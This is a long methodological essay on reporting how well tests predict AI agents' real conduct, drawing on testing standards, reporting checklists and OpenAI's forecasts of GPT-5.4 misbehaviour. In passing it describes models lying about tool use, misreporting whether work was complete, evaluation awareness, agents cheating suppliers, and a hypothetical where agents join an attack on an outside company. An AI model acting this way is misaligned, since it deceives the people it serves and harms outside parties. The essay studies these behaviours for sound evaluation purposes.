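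This is the strongest evidence of the three, because the criterion is what the model did with real users, and each rate has a known denominator. But it is deficient in ways that matter to the company. The data exclude business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The graders also judged only one reply at a time, so they could have missed a promise that the model made in one reply and broke days later. The category closest to broken promises was misrepresenting whether work was complete, where the forecast of 281 was close to the real rate of 259.

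The same graders labelled both the forecasts and the real conversations. Under Standard 1.16, authors should point out this kind of dependence. Suppose the simulation produces 10 genuine cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate is 40. If the graders wrongly flag another 200 per 100,000 in each set, the figures become 210 and 240, and a fourfold error looks like a 14 per cent difference. Williams and colleagues say they used previously validated graders, which may still be imperfect.

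The length of follow-up may matter too. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and its successor, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt and made other adjustments. Two weeks of data may therefore not represent the months that follow.

**Simulated deployment as the criterion.** The OpenAI study used simulation as the test and real use as the criterion. Its results give some reason for caution about making simulated work the criterion, as a team without access to real use might do by comparing game scores with conduct in invented negotiations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts taken from its own real conversations, some rates still differed considerably from those in real use. Differences between the simulated and real environments explained most of the largest forecast errors. Without those differences,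 the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

A realistic appearance also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. In an earlier comparison with GPT-5.2, a detector classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones as evaluations. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of every group of traditional tests that way. The simulation was evidently convincing, but the large errors for GPT-5.4 still occurred.

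Better simulations are possible. For coding work by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers used a second model to imitate the tools an agent would call. They gave it the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When another model was asked to pick the real record from each pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent without these aids. A simulated supplier would be harder to check, because no codebase shows how a human negotiator would react to a new offer.

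Outside evaluators also have limited access to the criterion. OpenAI acknowledges that they generally can't see real conversations, because these are private. Williams and colleagues found that outsiders could make rougher forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But only OpenAI could calculate those errors, since it held the record of what happened after release, so an outside team that publishes a forecast still depends on the developer to check it.

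Developers' own searches can also miss outcomes. In another post, OpenAI describes using AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then asking whether ChatGPT had caused it. This is a sensible way to look for unknown problems, but it would be a deficient criterion for broken agreements, because a user may be happy with an agent that saved money by cheating a supplier.

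### Why incident reports seldom serve

Lists of AI incidents record harm that has already occurred, but they are hard to use as a criterion because they usually omit the number of agents at risk. Suppose a list contains 12 broken agreements by agents built on one model and 3 by agents built on another. If companies had deployed 10,000 of the first and 500 of the second, the rates would be 0.12 and 0.6 per cent, and the model with fewer incidents would have the worse record. Publicity also contaminates the count, because journalists are more likely to report a failure by a famous product. Incident reports are more useful for deciding which events a criterion should cover, since they can reveal kinds of breach that the researchers had not considered.

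An incident report is more useful if it gives the number of agents at risk, but even then the incident may not work as a criterion. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents in a security test, and investigators find that 600 of them joined an attack on an outside company's systems. Readers can calculate a rate of 60 per cent, but if the agents could exchange messages, their decisions were not independent, and the attack is statistically closer to a single event. The agents were also in a test, not working for customers. To use the attack as a criterion, researchers would need earlier test scores that differed between agents. If all the agents ran on one model with the same instructions, they would share one score, and researchers could not tell from the attack whether a higher score predicted a lower chance of joining.

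## Reporting how accurately scores predict the criterion

The correlation coefficient is the most familiar summary of how well scores predict a criterion. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship. A manual for the cooperation test might report a correlation of −0.31 between scores and breaches of agreements, which means that agents with higher scores tend to commit fewer breaches. The company would still not know how many of the agents it accepts are likely to break an agreement.

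Standard 1.18 applies when a developer claims that a certain level of test performance predicts adequate or inadequate performance on the criterion, as in "agents that score above 75 are safe to use with suppliers". The developer should then report the level of criterion performance associated with each level of score, which here means the breach rates among agents above 75 and among agents below it.

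Suppose the team tests 200 agents, companies deploy them, and specialists use the 90-day definition to identify breaches. The outcome is whether an agent breached at least one agreement, and all the agents handled about the same number of agreements.

| Score | Agents | Breached | Did not breach | Breach rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% | 26–55% |
| Middling | 60 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 12–32% |
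| High | 100 | 8 | 92 | 8% | 4–15% |
| All | 200 | 36 | 164 | 18% | 13–24% |

If low, middling and high scores count as 1, 2 and 3, their correlation with breaches is −0.31. But the correlation would be the same if 12 low scorers (30 per cent), 20 middling scorers (33 per cent) and 4 high scorers (4 per cent) had breached. Only the first set of results gives a company that can't find enough high scorers a reason to prefer middling scorers to low ones.

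The comment on Standard 1.18 therefore recommends regression equations over correlations for linking specific scores to specific levels of the criterion. For a yes-or-no outcome it suggests logistic regression, which models how the odds of the outcome change with the score. In the table, the odds of a breach are 16 to 24 for low scorers, 12 to 48 for middling scorers and 8 to 92 for high scorers. They fall by a factor of 2.7 at the first step and 2.9 at the second, so a single factor of about 2.8 describes both steps well. In the alternative results, the odds barely change at the first step and then fall by a factor of 12, so a single factor would describe neither step well.

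The comment also warns against studying only people with extreme scores. If the team had saved money by following only the low and high scorers, the correlation would have strengthened from −0.31 to −0.38, and the company would have learned nothing about agents with scores in the middle.

Readers without statistical training may find rates easier to use than a regression equation. *Air Force Personnel Center Best Practices Guide Briefing Validation Results* (Morris, 2020) covers expectancy charts, which show how likely people are to do well when selected by a given method. One of its charts compares selection by a self-discipline scale, by an unstructured interview and at random. The company could use a similar chart to show that 18 per cent of agents picked at random from the 200 would breach an agreement, compared with 8 per cent if it picked only high scorers.

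### Counting pairs to find the area under the curve

RAGEE items 36 and 38 to 42 cover the analysis and its results, including a measure of discrimination. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), called AUROC in research on evaluation awareness. Readers can calculate it from the table by pairing every agent that breached with every agent that didn't, which makes 36 × 164 = 5,904 pairs. The test ranks a pair correctly if the agent that breached has the lower score.

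Each of the 16 low scorers that breached scored below the 48 middling and 92 high scorers that didn't, which gives 16 × 140 = 2,240 correct pairs. The 12 middling scorers that breached add 12 × 92 = 1,104, for a total of 3,344. The 8 high scorers that breached add none. Another 1,696 pairs are ties because both agents are in the same group (16 × 24, plus 12 × 48, plus 8 × 92), and each counts as half a correct pair.

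*AUC = (3,344 + ½ × 1,696) ÷ 5,904 = 0.71*

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. An AUC of 0.71 doesn't mean the test is right about 71 per cent of agents. Someone who predicted that no agent would breach an agreement would be right about 164 of the 200, or 82 per cent, but their predictions would have an AUC of 0.5 because they would be the same for every agent.

The ties make up 29 per cent of the pairs, so the AUC also depends on how finely the team divides the scores. With exact scores, the AUC could have been anywhere from 0.57, if the test ranked every tied pair wrongly, to 0.85, if it ranked them all correctly. A report should state whether the AUC comes from exact scores or from groups, particularly if the company will see only the groups.

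Item 12e of TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, covers which performance measures and plots are chosen and why. Item 23a requires confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups. For the AUC among the 200 agents, a common approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.61 to 0.81, and another common method gives 0.62 to 0.80. Intervals for subgroups will be wider. Among 50 agents that work in Spanish, 12 of which breached, an AUC of 0.71 would have an interval of about 0.53 to 0.89. The company could not conclude from this that the test works as well in Spanish as in English.

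The AUC also combines every possible cut-off, while the company has to choose one. If it rejects only the low scorers, it avoids 16 of the 36 agents that would breach (44 per cent) and loses 24 of the 164 that wouldn't (15 per cent). If it also rejects the middling scorers, it avoids 78 per cent of the agents that would breach and loses 44 per cent of the others. Readers can work out these figures from the counts but not from the AUC.

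### Calibration and a dispute within RAGEE

Suppose the test's manual had predicted breach rates of 20 per cent for low scorers, 10 per cent for middling scorers and 4 per cent for high scorers. Companies would then have expected 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 of the 200 agents to breach, but 36 did. The test is poorly calibrated, because the predictions were half the observed rates in every group. It still discriminates as well as before, with an AUC of 0.71, because the AUC depends only on the order of the groups, which the manual had right.

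The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the manual's rates were correct and the agents were independent, about 95 per cent of studies like this would find between 10 and 26 breaching agents. The setting or the criterion may have differed between the two studies. For instance, the manual's study may have followed agents for only 45 days, or involved suppliers that seldom made difficult demands. Readers should check that the two follow-ups match before concluding that the test is at fault.

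Poor calibration can change a decision even when discrimination is unaffected. Suppose accepting an agent that breaches costs the company three units and rejecting one that wouldn't costs one. At the manual's rates, accepting all 40 low scorers would cost 8 × 3 = 24 units and rejecting them would cost 32, so the company should accept them. At the observed rates, accepting them costs 16 × 3 = 48 units and rejecting them costs 24. A company that relied on the manual's rates would therefore make the wrong choice, even though the test ranked agents as well as the manual claimed.

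Violence risk assessments can have the same problem. RAGEE's supplement quotes figures from the MacArthur study of violence by people discharged from psychiatric hospitals. The expected rates of violence were 1 per cent in the low-risk group and 64 per cent in the high-risk group, and the observed rates were 9 and 35 per cent. The high-risk group's observed rate was still almost four times the low-risk group's. But the expected rates would have misled a hospital that expected one person in every 100 discharged from the low-risk group to become violent, or a court that thought a person in the high-risk group was more likely than not to be violent.

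These errors also went in opposite directions, so a comparison of totals could have missed them. If there were 290 people in the low-risk group and 80 in the high-risk group, the expected and observed totals would both be about 54 violent people. Predictions can be too extreme at both ends when researchers fit a model too closely to the people they used to develop it. Authors should therefore compare expected and observed rates at each level of risk. In their glossary, Collins and colleagues recommend a plot with estimated values on the horizontal axis, observed values on the vertical axis and a smoothed curve through the data. A small table is enough when there are only three groups.

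Some of the experts who voted on RAGEE wanted calibration indicators to be mandatory, but the final checklist requires only discrimination. There is a reasonable case for leaving calibration optional, because many risk assessments produce a score or a label such as "high risk" without a probability that researchers could compare with an observed rate. The cooperation score has the same limitation. A score of 70 per cent is a rate of cooperation in games, and researchers would have to specify what rate of breaches it predicts.

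That argument doesn't apply to assessments that state probabilities, where a good AUC could mislead a reader. A better rule would require authors to report calibration whenever the test, its manual or the study itself attaches probabilities to scores.

Even without that rule, readers can check the predicted rates, because RAGEE item 40 calls for the counts behind the results. With the counts for each score group and the manual's rates, a reader can calculate the expected numbers (20 per cent of 40, 10 per cent of 60 and 4 per cent of 100) and compare them with the observed 16, 12 and 8. The check is impossible if the manual's predicted rates are unpublished or if the report merges groups that the manual treats separately. Standard 1.18 allows much the same check, because it calls for observed criterion levels at given scores.

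TRIPOD+AI may also leave room for a paper to omit calibration. Item 12e names discrimination, calibration and clinical utility only as examples of measures to specify, so a paper that used the AUC alone, and explained why, could arguably satisfy the item's wording. The glossary suggests that all three are expected, since it describes evaluating a model as estimating its discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm.

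AI studies can also report calibration without discrimination. OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tool use was well calibrated, but it was a single rate for the whole model, so it couldn't show which of a company's agents was more likely to lie.

If users find that a manual understates the risk, the team can correct the predictions. For example, doubling them to 40, 20 and 8 per cent would match the results for the 200 agents perfectly, but only because the new figures come from those agents. The team would need to test a new group of agents to find out whether the revised predictions are accurate. Items 12f and 24 of TRIPOD+AI cover this kind of updating and its results.

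### Sample size, missing agents and unplanned analyses

Under item 10 of TRIPOD+AI, authors should explain how they arrived at the study's size and why it was large enough to answer the question. If they both develop and evaluate a model, they should do this separately for each part. For a cooperation test, an adequate explanation might be:

> We expected about 18 per cent of agents to breach an agreement and the test to have an AUC of about 0.7. With 200 agents, the 95 per cent interval for the AUC is about ±0.10. That is narrow enough to distinguish the test from guessing, but not from a rival test with an AUC of 0.75.

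The width of the interval usually depends more on the number of breaches than on the number of agents. If only 4 of the 200 agents had breached, the same AUC of 0.71 would have had an interval of roughly 0.42 to 1.00. To halve the original interval to ±0.05, the team would need about 800 agents and 144 breaches. These intervals are calculated as if the agents were independent, so they would be too narrow if the 200 agents were built on a handful of models.

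Standard 1.20 calls for an indication of uncertainty when authors use a correlation or another effect size to draw conclusions beyond their sample. The comment on the standard recommends standard errors or confidence intervals instead of significance tests, or at least alongside them. A correlation of 0.25 in a sample of 40 agents is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.52. The study therefore can't rule out either a useless test or a very good one, but a reader who saw only the non-significant result might conclude that the test doesn't work. With 200 agents, the interval for the same correlation would be 0.12 to 0.38.

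Readers also need to know how many agents are missing from the analysis and why. Item 20a of TRIPOD+AI covers the flow of participants through a study, and suggests a diagram. In the study of 200 agents, the team might have started with 230. Companies never deployed 15 of them and withdrew 10 before day 90, and another 5 had no agreements that fell due. If the 10 withdrawn agents were all low scorers that companies had removed for breaking agreements, including them would raise the breach rate for low scorers from 40 per cent to 52 per cent (26 in 50).

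RAGEE also distinguishes planned analyses from those researchers added after seeing the data (post hoc analyses). Making many comparisons will often produce a striking result by luck. If the team compares agents in 20 independent ways, such as by provider, language and size of contract, and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A cut-off can also look good by luck when the team tries every possible one and keeps the best, as in the earlier study of 40 agents. Under item 15 of TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report how they identified any thresholds.

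Post hoc analyses can still be useful. The team may notice, for example, that low scorers breached mainly in their first week with a new supplier, which would be worth testing in another study. The report should label this as a post hoc finding and state how many other patterns the team looked for. A registered plan lets readers confirm which analyses the team planned in advance.

### Combining the score with other information

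The company will probably know more about an agent than its cooperation score, perhaps including its results on a test of general ability. Under Standard 1.19, the analysis should include any other variables that are used with test scores to predict a criterion. The comment on the standard explains that separate correlations can't identify the best combination of predictors, because the predictors may be related to one another.

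For two predictors, the share of variation in the criterion that they jointly explain is:

*R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)*

Here r₁ and r₂ are each predictor's correlation with the criterion, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose a specialist rates how well each agent keeps its agreements. The ratings correlate at 0.30 with scores on a cooperation test and at 0.40 with scores on an ability test, and the two tests correlate at 0.60. Then R² is 0.166, and its square root, the multiple correlation, is 0.41. The ability test alone gave 0.40, so the cooperation test adds almost nothing. If the two tests were unrelated, the multiple correlation would be 0.50, and the cooperation test would be well worth running. A report that gave only the correlation of 0.30 would look the same in both cases, and a company that already selects its agents for ability needs to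 know which one applies.

Combining many predictors in a small sample can also make them look more accurate than they are. Ten measures with no real relationship to the criterion would still, on average, appear to explain 10 ÷ 39, or about 26 per cent, of its variation among 40 agents. That corresponds to a multiple correlation of about 0.5. The comment on Standard 1.19 therefore recommends cross-validation whenever feasible. The team could derive its weights from some of the agents and test them on the rest, or use a formula that estimates how much accuracy will fall in a new sample.

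### Raw and corrected coefficients

Researchers often adjust correlations upwards to allow for flaws in a study. Under Standard 1.21, they should report both the original and adjusted correlations, the procedure, and all the statistics used to make the adjustment.

One adjustment allows for an unreliable criterion. Suppose cooperation scores correlate at 0.25 with one specialist's ratings of how well agents keep their agreements. Two specialists' ratings of the same agents correlate at 0.60, which serves as the reliability of one specialist's ratings. The corrected coefficient is:

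*corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability of the criterion) = 0.25 ÷ √0.60 = 0.32*

The corrected coefficient estimates how well the scores would predict the ratings if the ratings contained no random error. It depends on the reliability used in the correction. With a reliability of 0.80 it would be 0.28, and with 0.40 it would be 0.40. The reliability also has to describe the criterion actually used. If the criterion were the average of the two specialists' ratings, its reliability would be about 0.75, and the corrected coefficient would be 0.29. An author who used 0.60 by mistake would overstate the relationship, and readers could detect the error only if the report gave the reliability and said what it described.

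Another adjustment allows for restriction of range, which occurs when the people or agents in a study differ less than those a user has to choose among. Companies might deploy only agents that did fairly well on the test. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points among all candidates and 10 among those deployed, the ratio *u* is 1.5, and the corrected coefficient is:

*corrected r = (r × u) ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)) = (0.25 × 1.5) ÷ √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25) = 0.36*

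The 200 agents show why such a correction makes sense. If companies had refused to deploy the 40 low scorers, the AUC for the remaining 160 would have been only 0.63. The test would have looked worse because it had already removed the agents that were easiest to identify.

But the formula assumes that the relationship between scores and ratings is a straight line over the whole range, including agents that nobody deployed, and that ratings vary equally around the line at every score. If low scorers behave no worse than middling ones, as in the alternative results for the 200 agents, the correction will overstate how well scores predict ratings. The formula also assumes that companies selected agents on the test score itself. Selection on price or ability would require a different formula.

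Applying both corrections gives about 0.46, nearly twice the original 0.25. Readers need both figures. From 0.46 alone, they could not tell whether the data showed a strong relationship or the authors had made large adjustments to a weak one. They might underrate the test if they saw only 0.25, because a noisy criterion and a narrow set of agents lowered that figure.

Corrections widen the confidence interval as well as raising the coefficient. With 200 agents, the interval for the raw correlation is 0.12 to 0.38. Dividing both ends by √0.60 gives 0.15 to 0.49, which still understates the uncertainty because the calculation assumes the reliability of 0.60 is known exactly. Morris shows how to calculate confidence intervals for a corrected coefficient, with a worked example.

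Researchers can also correct for random error in the test itself. If the cooperation test has a reliability of 0.84, dividing 0.25 by √0.84 gives 0.27. The corrected figure is useful for studying how a disposition relates to conduct, but less useful to the company, which must base its decisions on the imperfect scores. Standard 1.21 requires authors to label such estimates as adjusted.

### Borrowing evidence from other studies

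Meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, can make it reasonable for a company to rely on existing studies instead of running its own. The Standards note that correlations between a test and a criterion typically vary a great deal between studies. In some fields, much of that variation comes from small samples and from differences in score range and criterion reliability.

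For example, if the true correlation were 0.25 everywhere, studies of 40 agents each would usually find values between −0.07 and 0.52. Someone comparing a result of 0.05 at one company with 0.45 at another might wrongly conclude that the test suits only the second. Combining ten such studies would narrow the range to about 0.15 to 0.34. According to the Standards, a small local study may mislead when a large and consistent body of evidence already exists.

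Under Standard 1.22, when someone uses a meta-analysis to support an interpretation, the test and criterion in the new setting should be comparable with those in the earlier studies, and the user should point out any differences that might limit the comparison. The study that linked economic games to teamwork on scientific tasks could contribute to a meta-analysis of team performance but would be a poor fit for one on broken agreements with suppliers.

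The comment on the standard also covers moderators, which are features of a study that change the strength of the relationship. If five studies of agents that negotiate with people average 0.40, and five studies of agents that negotiate with other agents average 0.10, the overall average of 0.25 describes neither situation. In that case, the report should give separate results if there are enough studies. The date of a study is one possible moderator, and it could be especially important for AI, since studies from two years ago may be about models that companies no longer use.

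Standard 1.23 calls for a clear account of how the researchers conducting a meta-analysis found and coded the studies, corrected for flaws and looked for moderators. Individual studies often don't report the criterion's reliability, so the researchers have to assume a value when making corrections. They should state this value and show how the conclusion would change with another. The comment also calls for documented information on every study, so that an independent party can evaluate the analysis. For AI agents, this information should include the models tested, since ten studies may all rely on the same three models.

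## Disclosing interests, study plans and materials

The same agents can appear twice in a meta-analysis without anyone noticing. Suppose one team finds a correlation of 0.45 between cooperation scores and kept agreements among 40 agents, then publishes a second paper on the same data. Another team finds 0.10 among 120 different agents. The average of the two studies, weighted by number of agents, is 0.19. A reviewer who mistakes the second paper for a new study gets 0.24. The reviewer's confidence interval is also too narrow, because it is based on 200 agents when there were only 160.

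The last four items of RAGEE, 47 to 50, cover facts about a study that readers can't learn from its results, including whether its sample has appeared in earlier work. TRIPOD+AI has six such items, 18a to 18f, which Collins and colleagues grouped in a new section on open science. They include protocols, registration, data and code.

| What authors disclose | Item | Mistake a reader could otherwise make |
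|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the study | RAGEE 47; TRIPOD+AI 18a, which adds the funder's role | Treating a result as independent when the funder helped to shape it |
| Whether an author of the test is also an author of the study | RAGEE 48 | Taking a developer's own result for an outside check |
| Earlier publication of the findings | RAGEE 49 | Counting one finding as a finding plus a replication |
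| Reuse of a sample | RAGEE 50 | Counting the same agents twice |
| Authors' financial and other interests | TRIPOD+AI 18b | Overlooking a reason to prefer one result |
| Where to find the protocol | TRIPOD+AI 18c | Mistaking an analysis added later for a planned one |
| Registration | TRIPOD+AI 18d | Assuming that the published study was the only one |
| Availability of the data | TRIPOD+AI 18e | Accepting a summary that hides an error or an odd exclusion |
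| Availability of the analysis code | TRIPOD+AI 18f | Assuming that the calculation matches its description |

Reuse is harder to define for AI than for patients. Two papers may be based on the same transcripts, or on different games played by the same model. New games add information about that model but don't enlarge the sample of models. Authors should say whether they reused transcripts or ran new games on the same model.

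### Who wrote the test and who built the model

RAGEE item 48 matters even when researchers are honest. Someone who has spent years developing a violence risk assessment may settle doubtful cases in its favour without meaning to. They may also use it better than other people do, with carefully trained raters and complete files. In that case the high accuracy is real, but a hospital with less training shouldn't expect to match it. Either way, a reader who knows that the developer also ran the study has a reason to look for a study by someone else.

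In AI, one company may build the model, write the test, run it and publish the result. OpenAI came close to this when it forecast misbehaviour by its own models. Its researchers devised the method and checked the forecasts against conversations that outsiders can't see.

Under item 48, such a company would declare that authors of its report also wrote the test. The item would not make it declare that it had built the model, because nobody who studies violence builds the patients. Yet for a reader of an AI evaluation report, that is the larger interest, since a good result may help to sell the model. Item 18b of TRIPOD+AI covers part of the gap, because the authors' salaries and shares are financial interests. A declaration that adapted both items to AI might read:

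> We work for the company that built this model, and some of us hold shares in it. Three of us wrote the test. The company paid for the study, chose which version of the model we tested and could have stopped us from publishing. The team that trained the model had access to half of the test's games. Another of the company's models scored the transcripts.

Each sentence of the declaration relates to a different doubt. For example, if the training team had access to half of the games, readers will want separate scores for the two halves. If the company could have stopped publication, readers will want to know whether it has stopped other reports.

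Outside evaluators have interests too. The UK AI Security Institute wrote the sabotage scenarios it used on Anthropic's models, so item 48 would apply to it, although it didn't build the models. An evaluator may also rely on a developer for early access, free use of a model or permission to publish, and may want the same access next time. A developer that grants access on conditions can influence a study much as a funder can, even though this isn't funding in the usual sense. The evaluator should therefore state the conditions alongside the answer to item 18a.

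### Protocols and registration

A protocol is a written plan for a study, and a registration is a dated public record that the study exists. Authors following TRIPOD+AI state where readers can find the protocol (item 18c) and give the register's name and the registration number (item 18d). The checklist for abstracts also includes the registration details, so a reader who sees only the abstract can still look up the study.

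A protocol lets readers compare what a study did with what it planned. Collins and colleagues posted the protocol for TRIPOD+AI on 25 March 2021, 25 days before they opened their first survey. It set a threshold of 70 per cent agreement for carrying items forward. In the second round, an item on involving patients and the public in research got 69 per cent, but the steering group kept it for discussion, and it is now item 19.

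Collins and colleagues report one deviation from the protocol, an unplanned meeting with nine members of a patient and public involvement group. Two of them later attended the meeting that voted on the disputed item. The eight members of the steering group could also answer the surveys. With 200 people in the second round, eight votes could move an item's result by up to four percentage points. There were good reasons to consult patients, and the item may well deserve its place. Readers can judge the decision for themselves because the threshold, the vote and the unplanned meeting are all on record.

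Registration addresses the separate problem of unpublished studies. Suppose a developer runs the 100-game test five times on an agent that cooperates 70 per cent of the time in the long run, and publishes only the highest score. If the games are independent, that score will average about 75 per cent. The report could be accurate in every detail and still mislead readers. If the developer had registered all five runs, readers would know that four were missing.

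Registration is weaker evidence in AI than in medicine that the plan came before the results, because AI tests are quick. A clinical trial that recruits patients for two years is hard to finish before anyone registers it, but an AI team could play 100 games on Monday, read the results, register a plan on Tuesday and publish on Friday. The registration date is more convincing if something outside the team's control, such as the model's release date, shows that the data couldn't have existed yet.

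In 2026, OpenAI registered one set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the data existed and a revised set afterward. The date of the first set is convincing because the model was still unreleased. For the revised set, readers have to rely on the researchers' assurance that nobody had looked at the results. Such an assurance from a careful team is some evidence, and having both registrations also lets readers ask how much of the accuracy came from the change of method.

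A plan can allow changes. If the team with the 100 games discovers that its scoring program misreads "I won't defect", it should fix the program, say when it did so, and give the results with and without the correction.

### Sharing data and code

Items 18e and 18f require authors to say whether their data and analysis code are available, so a company can comply by stating that it will share neither. That is still more useful than saying nothing, because readers then know that nobody outside the company has been able to check the figures.

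For a cooperation test, the data are mainly the transcripts and their scores. With these, a reader could recount the replies that the program failed to parse or score a sample again with a different judge. Item 18f covers the code for cleaning the data and evaluating the model, while item 22 covers what someone needs to run the prediction model on a new person, including any restrictions on access. The same distinction applies to AI agents. Even if a team publishes all its scoring code, nobody can repeat the games after the provider withdraws the model, and saved transcripts are the only evidence left.

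Collins and colleagues recommend keeping the material in a repository that provides permanent free access, and giving its permanent identifier in the paper. A company's own web page offers less protection, since the company can revise or remove it. Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they developed the checklist, but they expect many of its principles to apply to studies of generative AI in health.

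### Manuals and technical reports

A test may stay in use for years, but a paper describes only one study, so test users need a document that brings the evidence together and is kept up to date. Chapter 7 of AERA, APA and NCME's *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014), "Supporting documentation for tests", covers such documents.

The documentation should include much of what the validity chapter already requires, such as the rationale, the recommended uses and warnings against likely misuses. It should also describe how the developer built the test, the evidence on reliability and the basis for any pass mark. Users need to know how to give and score the test and what qualifications they need to do so. Much of this is long established. The Buros Center for Testing, which publishes test reviews, also lists a clear statement of recommended uses as a requirement in its summary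 of the 1999 edition.

Standard 7.12 is directly relevant to the company and its suppliers: when people use scores to predict future behaviour, the test's users should receive the evidence for those predictions. A company that has to choose an agent this week can't use evidence kept in a developer's internal memo. Standard 7.13 therefore calls for supporting documents to be available to the appropriate people in good time.

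Standard 7.14 covers revisions, which are frequent in AI benchmarks. When a test changes substantially, its documentation should change too. If the team removed 12 of its 100 games because their instructions were ambiguous, an agent that had cooperated in 70 games, including only 2 of the 12, would now score 68 out of 88, or 77 per cent. A table that mixed the two versions would make the unchanged agent appear to have improved by seven points. The manual should therefore number the versions and indicate whether their scores are comparable.

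The Principles give a fuller list of what belongs in a technical validation report. Their general test is whether a researcher competent in personnel selection could work out what was done, reach an independent conclusion and repeat the study. The report should identify its authors and dates, state its purpose, and cover:

- the analysis of the work that the employer is hiring for;
- the search for alternative selection procedures;
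- the procedures studied, and how they relate to the requirements of the work;
- the criterion measures, if the study used any, and the research sample;
- the results, including findings that qualify the conclusions;
- the scoring method, and norms where they are relevant;
- recommendations for use, and cautions about interpretation.

Most people who write benchmark papers would find the search for alternatives unfamiliar. The company would have to consider other ways to choose an agent, such as a month of supervised trial orders, which might predict broken agreements better than any game. A report that never mentions alternatives can show that a test is better than guessing, but that is a low standard if the company would not have guessed without the test.

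### Openness and test security

Disclosing a test's questions can undermine it, because the scores no longer measure what applicants know if they can read the questions beforehand. The Standards therefore make test users responsible for protecting test materials at all times (Standard 6.7). When security affects what the scores mean, the test's documentation should also explain how to protect the materials (Standard 7.9). The British Psychological Society's guidance page, *Guidelines on testing and test use*, lists international guidelines on test security and separate guidance on what happens to test materials when a qualified practitioner leaves an organisation.

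These duties limit who sees the items, but the developer still owes users the evidence on reliability and validity. Psychologists who testify in court face the same conflict. Under the American Psychology-Law Society (AP-LS) guidance *Professional and other public communications*, they should try to have all the data they considered ready for inspection, whether or not it supports their opinion. That duty is subject to court orders, the rules of evidence and test security, so they may have grounds to keep the test questions out of a public file.

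AI tests leak in ways that human tests don't. Once a team publishes its test items online, a developer may collect them with other web pages and unintentionally train a model on them. Private items can leak too. A human candidate may remember a few questions imperfectly, but a team that tests a model through a provider's servers sends the provider the full text of every item. The team relies on the provider not to store the items or train on them, so it should report what the provider agreed to.

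Some items may also be kept secret because they describe hazards. A test of whether a model will help someone make a weapon may contain instructions that would help a reader make one. These items may need to stay private even after the test is retired, since the main worry isn't that they will end up in training data. Cooperation tests will seldom raise this problem, though a realistic scenario about defrauding a supplier might.

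Evaluators who withhold items can still let outsiders check a good deal, for example by publishing some of the items, as the organisers of the Concordia contest did with their scenarios. Suppose an agent cooperates in 85 per cent of 200 published games and 70 per cent of 200 private ones. If the games are independent, the 15-point gap has a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 23 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agent may have learned the published games, or the private games may make defection more tempting. Evaluators can largely rule out the second explanation by writing all 400 games first and choosing at random which to publish.

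Evaluators can also point outsiders to a public substitute for private data, such as WildChat in place of OpenAI's own conversations. Outsiders can then try the method, though they can't check OpenAI's figures.

Someone outside the team has to see the private items to check the figures themselves. An evaluator could let an independent reviewer read the items under a confidentiality agreement, score a sample of transcripts and publish a verdict. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the items before testing starts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The reviewer can recalculate the hash later and compare the two. A match shows only that the items haven't changed, so the reviewer still has to judge whether they are any good.

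The team can withhold its games and still publish the number of scenarios, the rules for writing and scoring them, a few retired examples, the agent's results on each numbered game, and who paid for the work. This information rarely needs to be secret, so test security isn't a reasonable justification for leaving it out of a report.

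## How often published reports comply in human testing, medicine and AI

Researchers in older fields often don't say who funded a study, though this is easy to report. Heus, Damen and colleagues (2018), in *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, found complete funding information for only 27 per cent of 170 clinical prediction models. An AI evaluation report that doesn't name its funder falls short of TRIPOD+AI, but the same omission is common in published medical research. Readers who know only the rules may mistake it for a problem specific to AI research.

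To audit reporting, researchers choose a set of papers, turn each requirement into questions, and have coders look for the answers. All of these choices affect the result. Suppose every paper gives three of the four details that a checklist requires in a title. An auditor who demands all four will report 0 per cent compliance, while one who gives partial credit will report 75 per cent.

### Psychological tests and violence risk

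Singh, Desmarais and Van Dorn (2013), in *Measurement of Predictive Validity in Violence Risk Assessment Studies*, examined reporting before RAGEE in 47 studies of 25 instruments, published between 1990 and 2011 and drawn from two earlier systematic reviews. All 47 studies gave an AUC. This may partly reflect how the earlier reviewers chose them, since a review that compares accuracy figures has little reason to include a study without one. About 60 per cent also gave another indicator, such as a correlation, but seldom defined or interpreted it.

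The studies also defined the AUC method inconsistently, often misinterpreted the results, and used different cutoffs for a "large" AUC. A hospital could therefore read that one instrument had "moderate" accuracy and another "large" accuracy when their AUCs were the same.

Nearly all the instruments sort people into categories such as "high risk", but only a minority of the studies calculated accuracy for those categories. This gap matters more to people who use the instruments, because a clinician who sees only the category needs to know how accurate the categories are. That can differ from the accuracy of the exact scores, as with the 200 agents. Singh and colleagues found no significant difference in reporting by year of publication, so reporting doesn't seem to have improved much by itself over those two decades.

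Some studies also omit reliability. *Violence risk assessment in psychiatric patients in China*, a systematic review, found that 15 of 24 studies of violence risk tools (63 per cent) reported information on reliability. None of six studies that used aggression assessment tools did. Those six studies examined risk factors for aggression rather than the tools themselves, but an unreliable tool would still have weakened their findings.

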